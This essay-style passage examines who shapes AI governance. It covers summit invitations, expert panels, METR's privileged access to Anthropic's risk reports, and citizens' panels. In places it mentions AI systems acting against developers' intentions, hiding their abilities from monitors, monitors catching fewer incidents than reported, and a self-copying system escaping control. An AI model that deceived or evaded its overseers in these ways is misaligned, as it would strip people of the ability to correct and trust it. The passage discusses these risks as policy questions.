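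More than 150 people took part in the nine forums, a broader group than attended the famous first day. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap in which they called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defence, but were much less specific about regulation. Thirteen civil-society organisations responded with a "shadow report" in which they asked for enforceable rules. Some of their allies had attended the forums, which suggests that an invitation let them speak but gave them little control over the conclusions. Senators also had other reasons to prefer research spending, which has fewer opponents than regulation.

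Britain took a similar approach when it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Besides governments and international bodies, the summit's published guest list named 86 organisations, of which 46 were academic and civil-society organisations and 40 (about 47%) were companies and related groups.

That percentage is less informative than it looks because it groups guests by employer. Grouping them by what they worried about would give a quite different picture. The organisers counted Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, as industry. Their academic and civil-society list included both the AI Now Institute, which concentrates on present harms, and the Center for AI Safety, which concentrates on the risk of human extinction.

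No trade union was on the summit's list of participants. More than 100 organisations and individuals, led by Britain's Trades Union Congress and two digital rights groups, signed an open letter complaining that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The signatories also objected to the government's decision to discuss "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general systems, and especially their possible catastrophic risks. Given that focus, a union official who attended would still have had to argue for discussing the software that manages warehouse workers.

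Schopmans (2026) argues in *The global governance of … what exactly?* that communities of experts, from computer scientists to civil-society groups, competed to define what AI is and what problems it causes. In doing so, he argues, they helped create what governments then set out to govern. A count of who attended a summit leaves out this earlier competition.

On the second day, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met a smaller group of governments and companies, and they agreed that governments should help test new models before release. It made sense to ask the companies, because only they could hand over the models. But most of the civil-society guests from the day before were absent, so they could not ask what would happen if a model failed.

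### Three ways to choose a panel

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to write ethics guidelines for AI. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, later complained that only four were ethicists. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons. He wrote that the phrase was removed from the final text under pressure from industry members. This is one participant's account, but the published guidelines do use the phrase "critical concerns" instead.

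Later bodies used more formal rules. The EU's code of practice describes how companies that build general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. The other two panels in the table assess evidence and do not write rules, though lawmakers may rely on what they publish.

| Body | Who chose the experts | Who took part | Published by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The European Commission chose the chairs, and others could register | 13 chairs and vice-chairs, and about 1,000 participants | Final code, July 2025 |
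| International AI Safety Report | The chair and his team chose the writers, and governments nominated an advisory panel | About 100 experts, with advisers from some 30 countries | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, plus an interim report and shorter updates |
| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General proposed members, and the General Assembly appointed them | 40 members | Preliminary report, July 2026 |

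For the EU code, the Commission looked for chairs with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, and tried to balance them by country and sex. Companies, universities, campaign groups and other interested parties could all comment on the drafts, but the companies that build the models also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, said in 2025 that this gave those companies privileged access, while others had to compete for attention in very large meetings.

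The chairs had a reason to listen to the companies, because signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. About 1,000 people could comment on the code, but a few companies could also choose whether it would apply to them, which gave them leverage that campaign groups lacked.

The code requires developers of the most powerful models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Earlier drafts gave large-scale discrimination higher priority, and rights groups objected when the third draft made assessing it optional. The final code does direct companies to consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for other risks. The change may reflect company pressure, but may also reflect the chairs' view that the Act deals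 with discrimination elsewhere.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, came out of the Bletchley summit. It summarises evidence without recommending policies. Governments nominated its advisers, but the writers had the final say over the text. Company staff and civil-society groups could review drafts. This arrangement keeps governments from bargaining over the report line by line, but it also makes the choice of chair and writers more important.

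Bengio also chaired the part of the EU code on reducing technical risks, so the groups behind the report and the code aren't fully independent. He is eminent enough to be an obvious choice for both posts, and one body can save a lot of time by using another's work.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws from a wider range of people. The founding resolution allows at most two members of any nationality. Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts* reports that more than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places, with backgrounds ranging from machine learning and cybersecurity to public health, child development and human rights. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists nominees from Senegal, Uganda, Pakistan, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

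Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, notes that the members come from companies, governments and civil society as well as universities. They serve for three years in a personal capacity.

Governments still contested the selection. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States requested a recorded vote in February 2026, and that the Assembly heard an objection that the panel's mandate went too far. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* adds that Ukraine feared a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, and that Iran wanted developing countries to have a voice. Although members may serve in a personal capacity, governments evidently expected their nationality to matter.

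On 1 July, the United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report, which warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027. A week after the preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that readers could not tell how the panel managed its members' interests. According to Citizen Portal, a UN official had told reporters that the panel's founding rules required safeguards against conflicts of interest. But the preliminary report named the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and included no declarations of members' interests.

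Other scientific bodies have stricter practices. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues prefer the European Medicines Agency's approach, and also want rules for when a member must step aside. They add that missing declarations are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. The article discloses that Dignum herself sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

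Their complaint about disagreement is at least as important. The panel is supposed to record where scientists disagree, but its report presents a broad consensus, with only the caveat that "no member endorses every point". If 38 of the 40 members accepted one conclusion and 21 accepted another, readers couldn't tell. The panel could publish how many members accepted each conclusion, and the main reasons for dissent, without naming anyone.

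Tucker and colleagues also ask why the report put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms that existing systems cause, and note that this emphasis matches the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. Those members may have persuaded the rest with good arguments, but without a record of how the panel ranked its topics, an outsider can't tell whether they persuaded the others or dominated them. Choosing members from many countries and disciplines gives more people a chance to object, but it doesn't show whether the panel gave their objections any weight.

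### Access to evidence as a qualification

Experts on these panels can be unable to judge the most important evidence because AI companies hold it. The UN panel warned that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel itself relied heavily on results from developers and people close to them. The panel had few alternatives. Access is a hidden qualification because a skilled scientist who hasn't seen a company's internal records knows less about some questions than an ordinary employee who has.

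A few outsiders see more than the public does. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the public draft and the full draft. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

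In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the company was right as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They had less faith in the company's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

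The reviewers based part of their opinion on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Suppose, for example, that a public report describes 20 incidents, of which the company's monitors caught 19, or 95%. The full report describes 20 more, of which they caught 11, so the true rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. An outside scientist who estimated 95% from the public report would have reasoned correctly, and more training in computer science would not have corrected her estimate.

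Even these reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without access to the records behind it, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review. They state that the company made no redactions, that its comments led only to minor changes, and that they changed no conclusions during its review.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before that review, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said that evaluators need expertise in how tests of AI models can go wrong and should hold no shares in the company. *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts the number of researchers at six. They have company laptops and office space. Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes, but it can still require redactions in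 certain categories, and METR may say publicly whether it considers them justified.

These terms were tested within weeks. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and noted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether the figure was closer to 1.3 or 1.97.

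The difference mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times.

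Other scientists can't fully check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, particularly for people who think the race is dangerous, but a company that only wanted to protect its commercial secrets would say the same thing. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Experts from other fields, who will not see it, might have interpreted it differently.

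So the public has to trust METR, and not everyone does. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small, too close to Anthropic, and dependent on access that Anthropic could withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where the rules on personal relationships would disqualify many such reviewers.

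METR's critical findings in October and November count against the suspicion that it will approve whatever it sees. The point about power still stands, because Anthropic invited METR and set the terms, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government inspectors. A legal right of access for evaluators whom the company did not choose would do much more to address this. Mowshowitz supports a faster remedy, in which Congress would subpoena the company for the full evidence.

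In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She says scientists outside the companies struggle to take part in debates about safety standards because they know so much less than people inside. A catastrophe would harm these scientists too, but they gain much less from rapid progress, so they would bring different incentives to the debates. Published evidence would also let them judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Cotra admits that METR did not publish the prompts or code it used in its own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

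### Gaining standing by publishing reports

Organisations can gain standing without an invitation by publishing a report. Digital tools make publishing cheap, and journalists and officials may start to cite the organisation as an authority. Lenoir and Anderson (2026), in *Expert Reports as Epistemic Participation*, studied 19 reports on AI's environmental effects from consultancies, technology companies, banks, think tanks and international organisations. They describe the reports as a way for organisations to enter expert communities and gain authority in them. An organisation may use a single report to try to find out the truth, win clients, promote a cause and learn a new subject.

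In 2019 Microsoft and the consultancy PwC predicted that using AI in farming, energy and transport could cut global emissions by 4%. Schneider Electric, which sells equipment for managing electricity, later estimated that AI's energy demand in 2035 would be between 2 and 13 times its 2025 level. All three companies know things about the subject that a university researcher might not, but they also have products or services to sell.

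Even a simple measurement depends on a choice of method. A hypothetical data centre uses 100 million kilowatt-hours a year from a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. By the location-based method, which counts the electricity it actually used, it emits 40,000 tonnes a year. If its owner buys enough renewable energy to cover 90% of that use, the market-based method gives only 4,000 tonnes, and the owner can publish that figure without stating anything false.

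Lenoir and Anderson find that international organisations in this debate, such as the International Energy Agency and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), tend to present themselves as hosts of a global dialogue. They promote inclusion but don't always account for differences in the quality of the reports' evidence. The study did not measure whether officials believed the reports, so it shows how organisations seek authority more clearly than how much they get. Officials can ask for a report's data and method before inviting its publisher to advise them.

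## Should people without technical training help decide on advanced AI?

The panels that advise governments on AI consist mostly of people with some relevant expertise. Most people who would live with the results have none, and political theorists have long disagreed about whether that is a reason to leave them out.

### The case for guardians

Guardianship is the idea that a small group with superior knowledge and character should govern everyone else. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture adapted from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Dahl (1985) finds versions of it in Plato, Confucius and Lenin's theory of the vanguard party. True guardians would understand what is good for the public, know how to bring it about, and care more about that than about their own interests. Dahl rejected the idea, but he tested it on nuclear weapons policy, which seemed to suit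 it best because few decisions are as complicated or could kill as many people.

Dahl's main reply is that technical skill doesn't give anyone special knowledge of which risks are worth taking. A weapons specialist can estimate how many people in Moscow a missile would kill, but whether it would be right to fire one after a Soviet attack had already destroyed American cities is a moral question. Dahl suspected that years of specialised work might even dull a person's moral sense.

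He imagines a choice between two strategies. The first has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if it failed, the war would kill almost every American. The second is more likely to end in war, but the war would kill only about a quarter of them. Suppose the chance of war is 10% under the first strategy and 40% under the second. Each would kill a tenth of the population on average, so expected deaths don't favour either. People have to decide whether they would rather face a more likely war or a deadlier one, and no expert can work out the answer for them.

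Dahl also thought the specialists had made mistakes in their own field. American planners put several warheads on each missile, although critics relying on common sense expected the Soviet Union to copy them. It did, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the centre meant to warn of an attack on North America had no reliable emergency power supply.

Voters do not have to check the technical details themselves. Dahl distinguishes delegating authority, which the public can take back, from handing it to guardians, whom only a revolution could remove. A regulator with wide powers to stop dangerous AI training would not be a guardian in his sense if an elected legislature could change those powers.

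In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko rejects Dahl's defence of democracy, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people have more of than others. Some people probably do judge risks more wisely, but someone has to identify them. Dahl argues that no regime has found a satisfactory way to choose such guardians, train them or remove the bad ones. AI builders, safety researchers and ethics researchers doubt one another's judgement. To appoint guardians to settle that dispute, a government would first have to decide whose judgement to trust.

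### Three arguments for participation

Fiorino, who worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, complained in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989) that American specialists kept refining their methods for calculating risk but did almost no research on how ordinary people could tell officials what they thought. In 1990 he set out three arguments for public participation, which a committee of the National Academies later used in its advice on risk.

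His normative argument is that leaving such decisions to technicians is incompatible with democracy, because people are entitled to a say in what happens to them. This would hold even if the public decided no better than the experts. His instrumental argument is that participation makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results. For example, a town that helped choose the site of a waste dump might be less likely to block it. His substantive argument is that lay people can judge risk as soundly as experts, or more soundly, because lay people notice things that experts miss.

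The normative argument is the hardest to rebut, but it supports elections as much as it supports any special exercise for citizens. The instrumental argument is easy to abuse, because an agency that wants only acceptance can hold a consultation and then do what it had already planned.

The substantive argument is stronger for some questions than for others. The Cumbrian farmers had decades of experience with sheep, but nobody has comparable experience with an AI system that improves itself. Many people have, however, worked for a company that ignored its own safety rules when a deadline was close, and that experience is relevant to whether an AI company's safeguards will hold.

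### Separating the technical from the political

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, proposed a division of labour. They thought technical decisions risked paralysis if made through the widest possible democratic process and popular opposition if left to the best experts. Sociologists had shown that people without formal qualifications can have expertise, but had not said how far participation should extend.

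They proposed separating expertise from political rights. Anyone with relevant specialist experience, such as the Cumbrian farmers, belongs in the technical discussion, while everyone else takes part as a citizen in deciding what to do. They later called these the technical and political phases of a decision. In *The politics and policy of the Third Wave*, Collins, Weinel and Evans (2010) said their main concern was to combat "technological populism", and recommended asking and answering as many technical questions as is reasonable.

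Wynne, who had studied the farmers, and Jasanoff, who had studied regulatory science, both replied in 2003. In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, Jasanoff argued that one purpose of public participation is to challenge the questions officials give to experts, who may otherwise do careful work on the wrong question. In *Technologies of Humility*, also from 2003, she recommended that governments examine how people frame a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and what society can learn from past failures.

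Wynne objected in *Seasick on the Third Wave* (2003), and again in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?* (2008), that officials call a new technology a "risk issue" and then assume that anyone who opposes it has misunderstood the risk. Opponents may understand the risk well enough but care more about something else, such as having to depend on a company they distrust. By choosing the question, officials determine which knowledge counts before the technical discussion begins. Wynne was not claiming that the public knows more science than Collins and Evans thought.

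Collins and his colleagues later took up part of this point in *Expertise revisited II*, which distinguishes the political framing of a dispute from its technical formulation and accepts that a different framing can call for different experts. That leaves a narrower disagreement about whether the political and technical parts can be separated. Wynne thinks they are so mixed in practice that nobody can separate them cleanly. He is probably right about whole debates, but people can often separate the parts of a single decision well enough to see who should answer each one.

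### One training run, four questions

Suppose a company asks a government for permission to train an AI system that will design its own successors with little human help. Officials have to judge how likely a disaster is, how much risk is acceptable, which people would bear it, and who may consent for them.

Estimating the probability is mostly a matter for specialists. It requires judging whether the company's monitors would detect a system that hid its abilities and whether anyone could still switch it off, and people who have never studied such systems can add little to that. But an operator without a degree who knows how often staff ignore the monitors' alarms would count as an expert by Collins and Evans's definition. If the specialists disagree, the public can't tell them which estimate is right, but can ask what would have to be true for the lowest one to be right.

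Knowing the probability of disaster would not settle how much risk to accept. Suppose the system would bring forward medicines that save 50 million lives if it worked, but would kill all eight billion people if it escaped control. Officials who only count lives should allow the training if the chance of disaster is below about 0.6%. If specialists' estimates ran from 0.1% to 5%, the officials would have no clear answer. But even if every specialist agreed on 0.5%, people could reasonably disagree about whether to go ahead. Someone who cares about the generations that would never be born would want a much lower limit, while a patient who will die next year without one of those medicines might accept a higher one. Dahl's argument applies here because an AI researcher has no special authority to choose between those limits.

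Who bears the risk is partly a factual question, and computer scientists are not the only people who can help answer it. The company's staff and shareholders would face the same danger as everyone else but would get most of the profit, so they have reason to accept more risk than others would. Economists could estimate who would lose work if the system succeeded. The people at risk also include patients who would die during a delay, who are easy to overlook because nobody knows their names in advance.

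Consent is the hardest of the four. *The arsenal and the ballot box* argues that one state's control of nuclear weapons cannot be democratic, because it leaves out everyone abroad whom the weapons would affect. The same is true of an AI system that could kill people everywhere, since Americans who voted to allow its training could not consent for people in Kenya or Belgium. Requiring every country to agree would let any one of them deny all the others the medicines the system might help develop. A treaty among many states would be better than one government's permission, but it would still leave out children and people whose governments ignore them.

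Wynne and Jasanoff would also ask who chose the question. Here the company did, by applying for permission to train this system. An official who considers only whether the system is safe enough to train will never ask whether a narrower one that doesn't redesign itself could produce the same medicines. Chemists and AI researchers would have to answer that, but no one will consult them unless someone raises the possibility, and people outside the industry may be more likely to raise it.

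### Sixty Belgians and three weekends

Governments have not yet asked a panel of citizens to decide on a training run like that, but several organisations have brought ordinary people together to discuss AI. Belgium did so in 2024, when it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. According to Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens’ panel on artificial intelligence* (2024), the organisers sent 16,000 invitations and selected 60 people at random.

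The Belgian presidency's own report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), describes a citizens' panel that met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April. On the first day, the members tried out 15 uses of AI, in fields from health to defence. They then questioned experts, discussed the subject in small groups and wrote nine messages, which they approved almost unanimously. They wanted AI to help people at work without replacing them, and wanted the EU to guarantee a right of access to it. They also warned that a few companies had too much power over its development, and suggested a robot tax as one way to pay for retraining.

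The members answered the same questions before and after the panel, on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree).

| Statement | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Citizens drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |

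These changes are large, but we can't tell what caused them. No control group of similar people answered the questions without attending, so some of the change could have come from the news. The members may also have been unusual from the start. They had to be willing to give up three weekends, and on the first day they already rated their interest in AI at 4.2 out of 5.

The panel's answers about jobs are also hard to reconcile with what it wrote. In its message on work, the panel listed rising unemployment among the risks, but by the end most members apparently rejected the statement that AI threatens employment. Perhaps they thought governments could prevent the harm, or perhaps they agreed to a text more pessimistic than their own views. The organisers rightly warn that the figures apply only to the people who took part.

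### Who controls the briefing

Petit and Oleart (*Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, 2026) give another possible reason for the rise in trust. They observed the panel and report that the organisers were concerned that members had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed the choice of speakers for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, but none from trade unions or digital rights groups. Members received no initial briefing on what AI is, though they did get a list of books and films that included a book by the president of Microsoft and the television series *Black Mirror*.

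Petit and Oleart call the result citizenwashing, meaning that officials used the panel to make existing policy look as if the public had chosen it. They note that the panel's scope covered how AI should develop but not whether it should. They also saw a moderator cut off a member who asked why a discussion of AI in war had mentioned Ukraine but not Gaza.

The evidence about the speakers is serious because the organisers were deciding which way the members' opinions should move. But Press Club Brussels (2024) reported that the members' worries about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment went beyond what the EU's AI Act covered, so they were not simply repeating EU policy. They also proposed a robot tax and called monopolies a danger to democracy, which a panel that only flattered the industry would be very unlikely to do.

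Organisers can also leave people too poorly informed to decide anything. In 2023 the European Commission held a panel on virtual worlds, organised in part by the same consultancy, Missions Publiques. Petit and Oleart describe how experts answered members' questions alongside an improvised comedy troupe that gave joke answers. In the final working session, one member asked for a definition of the metaverse. This shows that people can spend three weekends on a subject without learning the basics, but it is better evidence of poor teaching than of an inability to learn. By contrast, the citizens who reviewed gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, spent months questioning scientists on both sides about a single kind of research.

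One of the Belgian members abstained on a message he agreed with because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate. Others thought the panel knew too little about the economy to write about it. An organiser can reduce this problem by giving the panel a narrower question and letting rival experts choose some of the speakers. These experts could also read the briefing before the members do.

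### Larger samples and company money

A deliberative poll is a better way to find out what caused a change in people's views. Researchers survey a broad sample of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it with each other and with experts, then survey them again. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on the rules in Colorado's AI law, which covers software that helps make decisions about people. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, whom the researchers compared with control groups. If the control groups changed their minds just as much as the participants, the discussions would not be the reason.

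The margin of error on a single percentage is about 7 points with 202 people and about 14 with 52, so only large differences would be detectable in the Colorado group. Colorado had already passed its law in 2024, so the participants could help with amendments or with bills in other states, but not with the original vote.

The EPFL AI Center (2025) surveyed residents of French-speaking Switzerland about AI, then held a citizens' assembly that met for four full days and wrote proposals for politicians. The centre also researches AI, so it knows the subject well but has a stake in how the public sees it.

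Companies have paid for larger exercises. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help set rules for its models. The same year, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the ideas matched those in Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic trained a model on the public's version and found that it was less biased on nine social dimensions and just as good at language and mathematics. The participants could see their votes change how a model behaved, while the Belgian panel could not point to any law it had changed. But they had no say in whether the company should build a more powerful model.

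In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents in a forum run with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere as the other companies involved. The guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where they saw the most value in them, and both assume that companies will build the agents. The lab's announcement (2026) lists as one benefit that companies can develop products that are "responsive to public opinion", and the lab planned a forum with more companies later in 2026. Such forums are a sensible way to design a product, but they would be a poor way to decide whether to release one, because the companies that would profit chose what to ask.

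Involving the public well takes a lot of time and money. The Belgian members alone gave a combined 360 days. France's 150-member citizens' convention on climate had a budget of about €5.4 million. That would be too much for a town deciding whether to put cameras in a car park, but it is far less than the $100 million that California's SB 1047 set as the threshold for a large training run.

### Advice or power

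The most common complaint about such panels is that nobody has to listen to them. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, more than two months before the Belgian panel first met. Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel was never meant to serve a concrete policy goal, although officials promised to pass its work to politicians. Members asked for a follow-up and were surprised that the Belgian media took so little interest. The simplest remedy is for a government to consult a panel before it decides, and to promise in advance to answer every recommendation with reasons.

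Giving a panel the final decision would solve the problem of influence, but people who were not drawn by lot would have to accept the verdict of 60 strangers whom they could not vote out. Petit and Oleart quote the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who writes that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many". The panel's members would be guardians of a kind, although they would be chosen by chance and not for their wisdom.

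A small random panel can also miss the people with the most at stake. If 2% of a country's adults do a job that AI is about to transform, a random group of 60 has a 30% chance of including none of them. The panel can hear from such workers as witnesses, which is one reason the lack of union speakers in Brussels mattered. A panel works best as a source of advice to elected politicians, who then have to defend their decision to everyone else.

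### When there is no time to ask

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan argues that talk of extinction helps AI companies avoid democratic control. If everyone might die soon, he writes, public deliberation looks like a luxury, and the people building the technology can present themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians". He thinks pursuing artificial general intelligence is a choice about values, and that citizens can decide whether the police should use software to predict crime without understanding how engineers train a model, just as they can debate transport without understanding engines. He suggests giving citizens' assemblies real authority over contentious local uses of AI, such as facial recognition, and making developers demonstrate safety before deployment.

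This argument is convincing for facial recognition, whose effects people can see and describe, but less so for a self-improving system, because whether to allow one depends heavily on disputed facts about what it would do. O'Sullivan also makes fear of extinction sound more hostile to democracy than it has been. People who believe the danger is urgent can want more public control. The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence made strong public support a condition for lifting the ban, and Senator Sanders took his bill to Congress.

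Those who think urgency favours specialists still have a good case. If an AI system begins copying itself onto other computers, someone has to cut it off within minutes. Patients in an emergency room likewise don't expect the doctor to call a meeting, and the delay would harm them. The Belgian panel met over eight weeks, not counting recruitment, and a company can release a new model in that time. A mistake by badly informed voters could also be permanent.

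Patients can decide in advance what they want a doctor to do in an emergency, and legislators can do the same with AI specialists. After hearing from a panel of citizens, a legislature could set the conditions under which a regulator must stop a system, and leave specialists to judge when those conditions are met. This would be delegation in Dahl's sense, because the legislature could change the rules after each emergency.

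Urgency is also a better argument for stopping a system than for starting one. A regulator who halts a training run by mistake can usually allow it to resume, but a system's escape may be impossible to undo. When a company says it has no time to consult anyone before training, the deadline is usually one that it or its competitors chose. The company's best reply is that a rival will go ahead anyway. That could be true, and a long delay could then make everyone less safe, but officials should ask for evidence of the rival's plans.

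Secrecy is a more lasting obstacle. Dahl saw it long before he wrote about guardians. In a 1953 essay on atomic energy, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2016), he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" in that field. Some information about AI should stay secret too, such as instructions for a weapon or a method that would help every competitor build a self-improving system.

Lay people can be trusted with some secrets. American grand juries hear evidence in private, and elected committees oversee intelligence agencies. A citizens' panel could question evaluators who have seen a company's records, even if the panel had not seen them. To say how much risk they would accept, its members would need an honest range of estimates rather than the design of the system. They could trust that range more if evaluators not chosen by the company were free to publish their disagreements.
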